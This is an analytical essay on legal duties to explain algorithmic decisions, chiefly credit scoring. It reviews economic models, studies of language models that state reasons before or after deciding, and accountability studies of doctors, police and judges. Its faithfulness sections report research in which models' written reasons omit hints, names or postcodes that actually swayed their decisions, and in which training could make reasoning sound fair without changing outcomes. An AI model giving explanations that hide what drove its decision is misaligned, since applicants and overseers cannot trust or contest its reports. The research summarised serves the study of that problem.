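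The regulator's simple model reduced disparity more than the paper's introduction suggests. According to the introduction, it reduced the gap "by only 1.0 percentage points", but in the detailed results it reduced the gap *to* 1.0 point. That is nearly as good as the complex model with a general-purpose summary. Unless the regulator chooses the right summary, the complex model's advantage is therefore mostly accuracy.

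The restrictions also reduced accuracy more than one might expect from the approval figures. The targeted requirement eliminated almost half of the complex model's advantage over the regulator's simple one. Under that requirement, the complex model predicted repayment about as well as a commercial credit score alone. The simple model used only five variables and was not equivalent to a typical lender's scorecard. Most of its disadvantage came from that limit, since a linear regression using all the available variables had an error of 0.096.

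Even the near-zero approval gap depends on the cut-off. Average predictions for the two groups still differed by 4.0 points under the targeted requirement, slightly more than under the regulator's simple model. The requirement applied only to the model, not to the rest of the decision rule, so moving the cut-off could bring the approval gap back, and setting interest rates by the score could still leave minority borrowers paying more.

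The economists ran a second simulation in which the regulator worried about a recession. They assumed that a group of recently rejected applicants would all repay in good times and all default in bad times. The choice of summary made little difference, since either kind reduced the error in bad times from 0.178 to about 0.156, compared with 0.175 for the regulator's simple model. Both summaries relied on signs of past credit trouble, which predicted ordinary defaults and also identified the applicants the regulator was worried about. A targeted summary helps most when the regulator's concern has little to do with what drives the model's predictions.

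These results come from simulations on real data, in which no law imposed the requirements and no lender tried to get around them. The files in the disparity test belonged to people who had already obtained a credit card, so the "refusals" were hypothetical, and the economists inferred minority status from names and addresses. The results give good reason to think such a rule could change approvals substantially, but they can't show how much a real regulator would achieve.

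### What the explanation has to show

Suppose a law required the simulated lender to send the regulator its summary but did not let the regulator reject the model. The lender would keep the same model, and the approval gap would remain 4.5 points, unless someone's reaction to the summary made the model too costly to keep. The reduction in the gap comes from requiring the summary to show particular numbers.

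That requirement is a substantive rule because it limits which decision rules the lender may use. The explanation makes the requirement workable, because the regulator in the economists' model can't see the whole algorithm and would have nothing to set a limit on without a summary. A real regulator might be able to run the finished model on test applicants, measure the approval gap directly, and set a limit on that instead.

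Most explanation duties in current law do not require the explanation to show anything in particular. Regulation B sets no limit on how much late payments may count, and the CJEU's 2025 ruling lets a company apply any procedure that it then explains. Even under the CFPB's 2022 circular, a lender could use any model for which it could give specific and accurate reasons. A regulator that made monotonicity constraints compulsory would require every explanation to show something specific, for example that missed payments never improve a score.

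A regulator has to know what content it wants in an explanation before it can ask for it. The simulated regulator calculated its ideal model from the lender's data and took its five target numbers from that model. A real agency would need similar data, staff who could do the calculation, and a legal basis for preferring its numbers to the lender's. The CFPB weakened that legal basis for US credit when it removed the effects test from Regulation B.

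### Rules before training, before release and after release

A regulator must also decide at which stage to intervene. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2025) classifies rules by the stage of a model's life that they cover. Its terms "ex-ante" and "ex-post" refer to these stages, not to a decision about a particular person.

| Their term | What the rule covers | Example in lending | When a regulator can check it |
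|---|---|---|---|
| Ex-ante | The data and types of model a lender may use in training | A ban on postcodes | Before training, before release or after release |
| Ex-interim | The finished model | A limit on what a summary of the model may show | Before or after release |
| Ex-post | Results in use | A limit on the gap in actual approvals | After release |

Enforcing either of the first two kinds of rule before the lender starts using its model is a check before release.

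Gillis and colleagues see the most promise in rules about the finished model. A rule about training has to be crude, because the regulator writes it before anybody knows what the lender will build. A ban on postcodes, for instance, doesn't stop a model from inferring roughly where people live from where they shop. Rules about results can misjudge lenders, because results depend partly on luck, so a careful lender may suffer many defaults in a recession while a reckless one may do well in a boom. By inspecting the model, the regulator can judge what the lender chose to do with the information it had.

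Institutions can rarely test human judgement this way. A bank can run a model on 10,000 test applicants before using it, but can't do the same with a new loan officer before she starts work.

Inspection is expensive, so a regulator may prefer to wait for signs of trouble. Suppose it oversees 100 lenders, and a full inspection costs $200,000. Inspecting every model before release would cost $20 million. Comparing approval rates for $10,000 per lender, then inspecting only the ten with the most suspicious results, would cost $3 million. But those ten lenders will already have turned people away by the time the regulator inspects them.

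Discrimination law often works in this second way. If a screening tool selects men more often than women, the disparity starts the case, but the outcome can depend on whether the employer had a business justification for the tool it chose. Investigators then examine how the employer developed the tool. Until 2026, Regulation B applied a similar approach to lenders' models through its effects test. Without that test, a disparity in approvals is less likely to lead anyone to inspect the model.

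Gillis and colleagues also distinguish *mandates*, which prescribe what a firm must do, from *evaluation obligations*, which require it to investigate and document risks. Their example of an evaluation obligation is Article 9 of the AI Act, which requires a risk management system for high-risk AI. A developer could comply with such a duty by documenting a large approval gap and explaining why it considers the gap acceptable. An obligation to look for problems, like an obligation to explain a model, does not itself require the developer to change the model. Other provisions of the Act might still cause trouble for that developer, and in some cases an outside body has to certify a system before release.

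### Two competing firms that must explain everything

A regulator can also vary how much firms must explain, without saying what the explanation should show. Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, analyse this policy in a market with two firms. In their lending example, a firm might explain how two, six or all eight of the facts in an application affected the score. They argue that requiring full explanations can leave everyone worse off, including the customers the requirement is supposed to help.

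A customer's benefit from choosing a firm is

V + θq − p − t(1 − ξ)d.

V is the basic value of the product, q is its quality, θ is how much the customer cares about quality, and p is the price. The explanation level ξ runs from 0 for none to 1 for full. The distance d is how poorly the firm's method of explanation suits the customer, and t is how much a poor fit bothers her. For example, one firm's method may suit customers who want to know what to change, while its rival's suits those who want to know which facts counted most.

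The model rests on several assumptions:

- Explanations cost nothing, don't reduce accuracy and don't expose trade secrets.
- Customers always prefer more explanation, though they differ in which method suits them.
- Every customer buys from exactly one of the two firms.
- Better quality costs a firm more, and each firm chooses its quality before its price.

Full explanation makes the firms too similar. When explanation is partial, customers whose cases one firm explains well have a reason to stay with it even if it charges slightly more. At ξ = 1, both firms explain every case completely, so the last term disappears and customers compare only quality and price, which leads to a price war.

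In the simplest case, the firms use different methods but offer equal quality, and each can charge t(1 − ξ). Suppose t is $100, there are 1,000 customers, and each firm's only cost is the $1,000 it spends on quality.

| Explanation level | Price | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $20 | $9,000 |
| 95% | $5 | $1,500 |
| 99% | $1 | −$500 |
| 100% | $0 | −$1,000 |

As long as both firms stay in business, customers gain at every step, because they pay less and get explanations that suit them better. They lose only when the firms expect to make a loss and leave the market, since customers then lose the product altogether. When the two firms use the same method, the problem is instead that the model may have no stable outcome at full explanation.

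The result depends heavily on how customers choose. Mohammadi and colleagues find that the regulator can require full explanation without driving any lender out of the market if customers care much more about quality than about explanations. The harmful case arises only if customers pick a lender largely by how well it explains its decisions and lenders have little else to protect them from a price war. Real lenders also differ in their branches, brands and speed, any of which would let them charge more than the minimum. And if one lender did leave, its rival could raise its price, or a new firm could enter.

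The assumption that explanations are free favours explanation, so it doesn't produce the result. A realistic cost would give firms one more reason to object to a mandate. Even so, with the numbers in the table, two unregulated firms would each choose a level of 96 per cent, so a mandate would do harm only in the last few points before 100. Mohammadi and colleagues find that compulsory explanation at a well-chosen level generally leaves society at least as well off as a system in which firms may opt out.

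Explanation could still affect decisions in this model through quality, which may include the accuracy of the AI. If firms may opt out of explaining, use different explanation methods and compete mainly on explanations, a high enough level of explanation set by the regulator leads the better firm to offer explanations and improve its quality, while its rival offers none and lowers its quality. When the firms use the same method, the better firm lowers its quality and its rival raises it. The direction of the effect therefore depends on which methods the firms use, and most explanation requirements leave that choice to the firm.

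The model omits most of the reasons lawmakers have given for explanation requirements. It assumes that every customer buys, so it cannot represent an applicant whom both lenders refuse. In the model, nobody corrects a wrong file, contests a decision or complains to a newspaper, and no firm drops a factor because it would be embarrassing to name. A lender in this market could explain every factor in its score, including postcode, and keep using them all.

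## Language models that state their own reasons

Suppose the bank replaces its scoring software with a large language model and instructs it to approve or refuse the roof-loan application and say why. The same model now produces both the decision and the reasons. With a scorecard, the bank calculates the applicant's 120 points before it writes the letter, so the reasons in the letter can't change the score. A language model writes a small piece of text at a time and bases each piece on all the text before it, including its own. If it writes "she has only been in this job for five months" before its verdict, that sentence helps produce the verdict.

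Let M be the model, x the application, y the decision and e the reasons. The bank can ask for them in either order:

- **Decision first:** y = M(x), then e = M(x, y).
- **Reasons first:** e = M(x), then y = M(x, e).

A language model's stated reasons can affect its decision only if it writes them first, so asking for reasons before the decision may change the decision rule. A developer can also train the model with rewards that depend on its explanations. This training changes the model itself, so it could change decisions even at a bank that never asks for reasons.

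A model told to decide and then explain reads the whole instruction before it decides. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that a request for an explanation may influence the decision. A bank that uses such a model can rule this out by recording the decision first and then asking for the reasons in a separate request.

### What happens when the reasons come first

*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of whether it matters if a model explains itself before or after answering. Three small models answered survey questions as imaginary residents, such as whether they would support affordable housing an eighth of a mile from home. The researchers compared 360 answers per model given without an explanation with matching answers given just before or just after a brief explanation.

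| Model | Answers that differed, explanation after | Answers that differed, explanation before | Average shift with explanation before (4-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.6% | 20.6% | −0.16 |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.6% | 29.7% | −0.01 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4% | 35.3% | −0.36 |

The models' answers were partly random, so some would have differed even if the researchers had repeated the same question. This randomness probably explains much of Phi-4's 20.6 per cent, but the order clearly mattered for the other two models. Nearly a third of Phi-4's answers were different, but its average support hardly moved because about as many answers became more supportive as less supportive.

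Whether a model reasons before or after it decides can also change the kind of reasons it gives. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) gave models dilemmas about whom to save. Models that reasoned first chose more often to save a group over an individual. Reasoning written before a decision appealed more to duties, while explanations written afterward appealed more to consequences.

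Some *reasoning models*, which developers train to write out their working before they answer, are less sensitive to such requests. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) asked models to make risky choices with no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a mathematical one. The choices of conversational models shifted, but those of four of the seven reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, stayed largely stable. An instruction to give reasons may have little effect on a model that already reasons before answering.

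### Hiring

Unlike those experiments, *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) examined decisions about applicants. It tested 18 models on 4,100 invented résumés for 100 jobs in Singapore. The résumés for each job listed the same qualifications and differed only in details, such as languages and hobbies, that suggested the candidate's ethnicity and gender. The models judged the résumés both with and without first writing two or three sentences of reasons.

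Stating reasons did not make the models fairer on average. In head-to-head choices, the gap between the most and least successful groups rose from 6.5 to 7.2 percentage points. When the models scored each résumé separately, it rose from 6.3 to 7.2. Both increases were small. Some models improved while others got worse, and the researchers found no consistent direction across models in any of their tests.

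Writing reasons also seems to have led the models to draw more distinctions between equally qualified candidates. All the candidates for each job should have tied for the top score, but the average group had a résumé with the top score for about 30 per cent of jobs when the models gave no reasons, and about 24 per cent when they did.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave three commercial models real résumés under different names, told them not to discriminate, and included a description of the employer, Meta. When the models answered only yes or no, they offered interviews to Black candidates 6 to 9 per cent more often than to White candidates with the same résumé. The gap disappeared when the models reasoned first, but it came back when the researchers told them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. For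 this last test, the researchers replaced one of the models because it rejected almost everyone. An employer that tested its system without the selectivity instruction could have concluded that asking for reasons had solved the problem.

### Lending and other predictions

The largest count of changed decisions comes from *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (Pan, Daly and colleagues, 2026). It ran three reasoning models with their thinking switched on and off, using up to 5,000 records from each of three datasets. The models had to predict whether someone would default on a credit card, earned over $50,000 or would commit another crime within two years. For one of them, Qwen3-32B, the published rates imply the following changes:

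| Prediction | Share that changed with thinking on | Main direction |
|---|---|---|
| Will default on a credit card | 4% | From yes to no |
| Earns over $50,000 | 8% | From no to yes |
| Will reoffend within two years | 18% | From no to yes |

Requiring this model to think first would have kept many more people in custody if a court had used it to decide whom to release, and would have made loan approval slightly easier if a lender had used it.

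Pan and colleagues also ran each record twice, changing only the person's sex or race. With thinking off, the two predictions differed in 688 of 41,404 pairs, or 1.7 per cent. With thinking on, they differed in 3,576 pairs, or 8.6 per cent. Thinking removed 620 of the original differences and created 3,508 new ones. In the credit data, the number of differing pairs rose from 158 to 1,187 out of 14,975.

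Yet the average gaps between groups changed by at most 3.5 percentage points, and were as likely to shrink as to grow, because the new differences mostly cancelled out. In the credit data, the models now predicted default for only the man in 569 pairs and for only the woman in 614. A regulator comparing approval rates for men and women would see almost no sign of these differences, although hundreds of people would have received a different prediction if their file had listed the other sex.

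Part of the increase arose because nearly all the pairs agreed to begin with. When thinking changed only one prediction in a pair, it usually broke an agreement. Some of the differences may also not be specific to sex or race, because long reasoning can go differently after almost any change in wording. To show that sex or race was especially important, researchers would also need to change an irrelevant word and count how many predictions differed.

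Newer models may have smaller average gaps between groups for stated reasons to widen or close. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The requests covered hiring, lending and medical triage, and the applications differed only in the applicant's name. With reasoning switched off wherever possible, none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a statistically reliable difference. In hiring, Black candidates scored 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, too small a difference to pass the researchers' test. In a small rerun with reasoning on, using two models in one of the three areas, this gap was closer to zero.

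The averages are encouraging, but they do not contradict Pan and colleagues, who also found small average gaps. A name is a weaker signal of an applicant's sex than a file that states it. Salary estimates may still differ where interview decisions do not. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), all five models tested estimated salaries about 1 to 3 per cent higher for male versions of matched résumés.

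### Whether reasoning makes decisions more accurate

Results from medicine suggest that lawmakers should not count on stated reasons to make decisions better overall. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, tested 95 models on 87 tasks based on real clinical text, such as classifying a diagnosis or extracting facts from a patient's record. When told to reason step by step, 82 of the models scored lower on average. GPT-4o lost 3.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 1.6, and weaker models generally lost more. The other 13 models gained between 0.1 and 2.2 points.

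The losses were smaller when the reasoning stayed close to the medical facts in the record. These models are now old, and many of the tasks depend more on careful reading than on judgement. But a bank that has a model read payslips and tenancy agreements uses it for fairly similar work.

Other tests show a benefit from reasoning. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), a small model that compared pieces of writing gave more consistent verdicts with thinking turned on, and was less swayed by factors such as the order in which it read them. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning weakened stereotyped associations in some but not all models. However, *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found that common errors of human judgement did not reliably decline in any model as it reasoned for longer. It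 tested models from four families with progressively higher limits on thinking, over 12,350 requests.

One possible explanation is that models often settle on an answer early, so much of the reasoning they write before stating it makes no difference to the decision. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interrupted models after each sentence of their reasoning and made them answer at once. In a small model, Qwen3-4B, the answer changed at some point in only 32 per cent of questions. On average, the model wrote another 760 tokens (words or parts of words) after it had settled on its final answer. When the models had to choose which software tool to use, their answers almost never changed.

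### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Researchers usually test whether a model's stated reasons reflect what influenced its answer by asking it a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint. Researchers then measure the share of switched answers whose explanations mention it.

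Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They found that planted features systematically swayed models whose explanations never mentioned them. In 2025, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when hints changed the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Even so, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned such cues much more often than other models.

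Young ran the same kind of test on 12 reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 again, with 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The rate of mentioning the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training mattered more than its size. Three ways of classifying whether an explanation mentioned the hint gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases, so the exact figures depend on the method.

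Young's most important result for explanation law is the difference between the models' thinking and their answers. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the thinking but only about 28.6 per cent of the answers. A bank would normally send an applicant something like the answer, so she could receive an unfaithful letter while the bank's records contained a more faithful account.

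Real applications rarely contain a hint as obvious as an expert's opinion. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) found that all 15 models they tested were less likely to record a decision to follow a cue when they had to infer the cue from raw material such as emails.

Hiring allows a more direct test because the candidate's name can serve as the cue. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the race or gender suggested by the name. Its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. The tone of an explanation can be just as uninformative. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, the written reasons were almost equally positive about the male and female versions of a résumé, even though the salary estimates differed.

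*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, found that reading a model's explanation of one decision helps to predict its decisions in similar cases. This held for every model tested, and for the best ones the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Such an explanation could help the woman with the leaking roof to plan, even if it left out some factors in her case. But the paper also found highly misleading explanations. In one dilemma, swapping the pedestrians' genders led a model to act against its stated reason.

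Critics also question the planted-cue test. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that current tests of faithfulness do not suit language models, partly because seemingly irrelevant changes to a prompt can alter the answer. A model might switch to C because the prompt changed, not because it relied on the expert. Researchers can reduce this problem by repeating the question and adding irrelevant remarks for comparison. Sensitivity to the prompt is a less convincing explanation for the 63 decisions that changed with a candidate's apparent race or gender, but some of those may have changed with any new name.

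### Training models on their explanations

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a way for developers to reward a model for faithful explanations during training. A program inserts a detail into a case, then checks whether the decision changes and whether the explanation mentions the detail. The goal is for the explanation to mention the detail if and only if it changed the decision.

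| | Letter mentions the postcode | Letter omits the postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Postcode changed the decision | Faithful | Unfaithful |
| Postcode made no difference | Unfaithful | Faithful |

Suppose the bank's model refuses the woman because of her postcode and the letter omits it. Training can correct this by making the model mention the postcode, which changes the letter, or by making it stop relying on the postcode, which changes the decision. Both count as faithful, so a developer who measures only faithfulness won't know which one happened. The developer would also have to compare the model's decisions before and after training.

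*Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025) uses a model's reasons to choose its decision. The model reasons through the same case several times, a second model scores each step for fairness, and answers with fairer reasoning get more weight. Suppose three attempts at a loan application end in refusal, with fairness scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, and two end in approval, with scores of 0.8 and 0.7. A simple vote would refuse the loan by three to two, but the weighted vote approves it by 1.5 to 0.7.

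Scoring a model's reasoning for fairness can work only if unfairness shows up in the text. For the 63 résumés that Karvonen and Marks examined, a scorer would have found no mention of race or gender to penalise. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that bias in the reasoning of five models was not highly correlated with bias in their answers (mostly below 0.6). A model trained on such scores might also learn to sound fair without changing its decisions.

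Karvonen and Marks got more reliable results by ignoring the explanations. They located signals for race and gender inside four openly available models and set those signals to a neutral value while the models ran. The gaps in interview rates typically fell below 1 per cent, and always below 2.5 per cent, even in conditions where instructions had failed. A substantive rule against discrimination would give an employer a reason to do this, but a duty to explain might not, because the models' stated reasons already sounded neutral.

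### What a legal duty adds

The explanation laws described earlier do not require a model to write its reasons before it decides. The bank can let the model decide first and ask for reasons only after a refusal, which leaves the decisions unchanged. This is also cheaper than having the model write reasons for every applicant.

The bank might even be able to influence which reason appears. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), models explained refusals that several rules could justify. Haiku, a model from Anthropic, was told that the first matching rule decides, and 96 per cent of its explanations with a single reason gave the first one listed. Reversing the list changed Haiku's most frequent reason in 92 per cent of cases. Those explanations followed the instructions correctly, but a bank could use the same approach to put "short time in job" above "postcode", changing the reasons in its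 letters without changing which applications it refuses.

Reasons written afterwards may still fall short of what the law requires. The CJEU requires an account of the procedure "actually applied", and Regulation B requires the principal reasons for the refusal. A text that a model writes to fit an existing verdict is weak evidence of either. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* warns that a fluent but unfounded explanation of a credit decision can be more persuasive than the correct one. Loan officers' accounts of their own decisions are also selective, as defenders of such texts can point out, but this does not show that the model's letter is accurate. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) discusses the view that people explain their own decisions selectively.

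A court that insisted on faithful reasons could push the bank to make the model reason before it decides. Some decisions would then change, but the law would have little control over which ones. In the experiments, reasoning first removed a racial gap under one set of instructions but left a gap under another, and it made one model more lenient about credit and harsher about crime. The reasons in the bank's letters might still not be faithful. The bank might instead use the language model only to read documents and let a scorecard decide, so that it could calculate the reasons from the scorecard's points. In that case, the duty to explain would have changed the bank's decision rule much more than any instruction to the model would.

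Many deployers would use reasoning anyway because they expect it to improve results. Vohra and Ravikiran could not switch it off in one of the five models they tested. A deployer that already uses reasoning can comply by adding a short summary at the end, so the law has not caused any effect the reasoning has on its decisions. The law is more likely to matter where a deployer would otherwise have chosen quick answers without reasoning to save money.

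Whichever order the bank chooses, it can test a letter before sending it. If the letter gives the woman's short time in her job as the reason for refusal, the bank can increase that time in her file, run the application many times, and see whether the model approves her more often. It can then restore the original figure, change her postcode, which the letter does not mention, and repeat the test. If only the postcode changes how often she is approved, the letter is wrong, and the bank has found a factor in its decision rule that the model's explanation left out.

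## How explanations affect the staff who make or review decisions

An explanation requirement can also change the bank's decision rule by affecting how the loan officer who refused the roof-loan application decides, even if the model stays the same. She may have to give reasons for her decisions, or the bank may show her an explanation of the score and expect her to decide better with it. Article 13 of the AI Act, which requires developers to help deployers interpret a system's output, depends on staff using what they are shown.

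The best evidence on how giving reasons affects decisions comes from doctors, police officers and judges who worked without AI. Studies that showed people explanations did involve AI, but they give much less reason to expect better decisions. The test in both cases is whether final decisions changed, because staff can trust a system more when it comes with explanations and still decide exactly as before.

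### Doctors who had to justify antibiotics

Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for respiratory infections that antibiotics can't cure. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, the plan for a large trial, pointed out that more teaching would achieve little if doctors already knew the guidelines. The researchers therefore tested interventions at the moment of prescribing. They randomly assigned 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles, with 248 clinicians, to receive up to three of them.

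Meeker, Linder and Fox (2016) reported in *Effect of behavioral interventions on inappropriate antibiotic prescribing among primary care practices* that two interventions reduced such prescribing. One, called "accountable justification", prompted clinicians to enter a justification when they ordered an antibiotic for a diagnosis that didn't call for one. The other sent clinicians emails comparing their prescribing with that of their peers.

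Balbi's *Interventions Cut Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* reports that, with the justification prompt, the rate of inappropriate prescribing fell from 23 per cent to 5 per cent over 18 months. Most of that fall would have happened without the prompt. The rate also dropped in the control practices, whose clinicians had received education and knew that researchers were watching them. MDedge's *Behavioral interventions cut inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* reports that the two successful interventions lowered the rate by 5.2 and 7.0 percentage points relative to the control practices.

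The effect faded once the duty ended. USC Price School's *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work* reports that over the next 12 months, inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1 to 10.2 per cent among clinicians who no longer had to justify themselves, while it fell from about 14 to 12 per cent in the control practices. The difference between the groups shrank from roughly 8 points to 2. The clinicians apparently hadn't formed a lasting habit, so a legislature that wanted this effect would have to keep the duty in place.

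Not every trial has found an effect. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (Persell, Doctor and colleagues, 2016), an earlier randomised pilot, found that justifications made no significant difference to clearly inappropriate prescribing, though pilots are usually too small to rule out a moderate effect. *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a 2026 review of eight randomised trials involving children, found that interventions with accountability and feedback worked more consistently than those that relied on better communication or on digital tools alone.

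It is less clear why the prompt worked. Clinicians had to write a reason only if they prescribed antibiotics, so they could avoid the work by not prescribing. Some may have thought harder about the patient, and others may have just wanted to avoid typing. The difference may not matter for the decision itself, since the patient goes home without antibiotics in both cases, but it matters a great deal for predicting what a duty to give reasons will do elsewhere. A duty that works through inconvenience will discourage whichever option requires the paperwork, even when that option is right.

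### Police officers who had to hand in their reasons

New York police officers used to stop, question and sometimes search hundreds of thousands of people a year. They recorded each stop on a form made up mostly of check boxes, and they were also supposed to note the details in their notebooks. On 5 March 2013, a memo from the chief of patrol introduced a requirement to photocopy the notes explaining each stop and give them to a supervisor after every shift.

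Mummolo's *Modern Police Tactics, Police-Citizen Interactions, and the Prospects for Reform* examined about 830,000 stops between 2008 and 2015 in which officers suspected someone of carrying an illegal weapon. Before the memo, about 3.5 per cent of these stops produced a weapon. On the day of the memo, the rate jumped by between 1 and 5 percentage points, depending on the statistical model. Officers made as many as 120 fewer stops a day, but the number that produced a weapon did not fall at that point. Officers had apparently given up the stops least likely to produce one.

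The police department did not assign the new duty to officers at random, so Mummolo's comparison of stops just before and just after the memo assumes that nothing else relevant changed that day. Earlier data support this assumption, because the weapon rate had been steady for years, even in 2012, when the number of stops dropped sharply. Making fewer stops had not by itself made them more accurate. The memo also surprised officers. Plaintiffs in a lawsuit over the stops had asked for written narratives for ten years without success, and the department issued the order one day after they asked again.

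Six officers gave interviews, and several described the memo as a threat. "They're really watching us now," one remembered thinking. This is mechanism (b) inside an organisation. Officers avoided stops they would have had trouble explaining because a supervisor might react badly to a weak explanation. Supervisors also had a standard to apply, since American law allows such stops only when an officer can point to specific facts suggesting a crime. Without that substantive rule, a supervisor reading "he looked nervous" would have had less reason to object.

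The records may be misleading. Suppose officers make 1,000 stops and find 35 weapons, a rate of 3.5 per cent. If they don't record 300 of the stops that found nothing, the rate rises to 5 per cent without any change on the street. Mummolo looked for signs that officers were relabelling failed weapon stops as stops for other crimes and found none. Stops for other crimes also fell, and the share of them that produced a weapon hardly changed. But Princeton University's *Police officers highly motivated by supervisor scrutiny* (2017) reports his caution that reporting bias is always a concern, that the data cover one city, and that it is hard to tell how long the effect lasted. *Simulating Reform* (2026), an article about the persistence of the practice, cites official figures showing a fall from nearly 700,000 stops in 2011 to fewer than 10,000 by 2020, but these exclude any stops that officers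 didn't record.

Officers became more selective on average, but even Mummolo's figures show no evidence that this closed the racial gap in how often stops found a weapon. Some estimates suggested larger gains in neighbourhoods with more white residents. A legislature that adopts a duty to give reasons in order to reduce discrimination should therefore not assume that better average accuracy will reduce it.

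### Judges who wrote before they decided

Experiments with judges show more clearly than the prescribing trial whether explanation requirements change how people think or only lead them to avoid paperwork, because the judges had to reach a verdict either way. Liu (2016) recruited 145 serving judges in the Chinese province of Zhejiang for *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*. In one case, three men on a motorcycle robbed a woman, who then chased them in her car and hit them, and one of them died. The judges had to decide whether she had acted in lawful self-defence or committed manslaughter.

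Some judges also read that the woman was a government official and that the stolen money was a bribe, for which she would face a separate trial. This information should not have affected the verdict. Liu randomly assigned the judges to decide at once, after writing reasons, or after waiting a minute.

| Procedure | Average sentence if judges knew of the bribe (years) | Average sentence if they did not (years) | Gap |
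|---|---|---|---|
| Decide at once | 2.04 | 0.74 | 1.30 |
| Write reasons first | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Wait one minute first | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.33 |

Writing reasons and pausing for a minute each seem to have removed most of the prejudice against the corrupt official, so the benefit may come more from slowing down than from composing an argument. The groups were small, with 24 and 27 judges in the two that decided immediately. The reduction in the gap between the first row and the second was only marginally significant, so chance could still explain it.

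In a second case, a man had stolen from his co-workers, and some judges learned that he had recently served a sentence for theft. Chinese law treats this as grounds for a longer sentence, and these judges added about a year for it whether they wrote reasons first or decided at once. Writing reasons appears to have weakened the influence of an irrelevant fact but not of a relevant one.

In a separate set of experiments, Liu had some judges write their reasons before giving a verdict and others afterwards. The case involved a poor man who had hit a pedestrian while rushing his pregnant wife to hospital by motorcycle, and the judges had to decide whether to reduce the compensation he owed. Judges who wrote their reasons first were more inclined to apply the law as it stood and less confident in their decisions, at 56 per cent on average compared with 69 per cent. Both groups wrote reasons, so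 the comparison isolates the effect of timing.

*Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* studied the tension between legal rules and a judge's sense of fairness. According to Bar-Ilan University's *Judicial decision making*, judges who wrote justifications kept closer to formal legal norms and relied less on discretion to reach a fair result. Whether this is an improvement depends on how good the rule is. A loan officer who must write reasons may likewise stick to the bank's lending policy in cases where she would otherwise have made an exception.

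The effect may also be limited to people with professional training. In a Swedish pilot study, Zenker (2018) told professional and lay judges to give reasons for and against before assessing a mock case that contained biasing information. The instruction had a small effect on the professionals and no detectable effect on the lay judges.

### Who asks for the reasons, and when

Psychologists had been studying such effects for decades as effects of accountability, the expectation that one may have to justify oneself to others. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this research and found that accountability can reduce bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. The result seems to depend largely on what people know about their audience and whether they have already made up their minds. People who know what the audience wants may supply it, and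 people who have already decided may look for arguments that they were right.

In *Do the Right Thing*, advertising agency staff who had to justify themselves in a simulated meeting about an advertisement did not always emphasise the most accurate information. Accountability could also lead them to favour information acceptable to the colleagues they answered to. Hall (2015) lists other harms that researchers have linked to accountability, including more age stereotyping and flawed performance evaluations.

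Judges, too, defend decisions they have already made. Liu describes an earlier experiment by Spamann and colleagues in which judges wrote their reasons after reaching a verdict. The defendant's irrelevant personal characteristics had influenced the verdicts, but the written reasons discussed precedent and policy and never mentioned those characteristics. In *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, Liu and Li (2019) found that judges may use various legal techniques to justify a decision swayed by an improper factor. The language models' explanations similarly left out the hint that had changed their answer.

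It helps that a US loan officer knows before she opens a file that a refusal letter will need reasons. But she can write them after she has decided, choose from short stock phrases, and send them to an applicant who can rarely check them. The New York officers, by contrast, had supervisors who saw their notes the same day and could punish them. Liu's judges had no such reader. Telling some of them that law students would discuss their decisions anonymously made no measurable difference, though Liu thinks this may only mean that the prospect was too mild to affect them.

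### What carries over to automated decisions

A trained model can't anticipate having to justify its scores, so it will give the woman 87 per cent whether or not the bank must later explain the number. The evidence from doctors, police officers and judges therefore doesn't apply to the scoring itself, and the analogy between a judge's reasons and a model's is weak in this respect.

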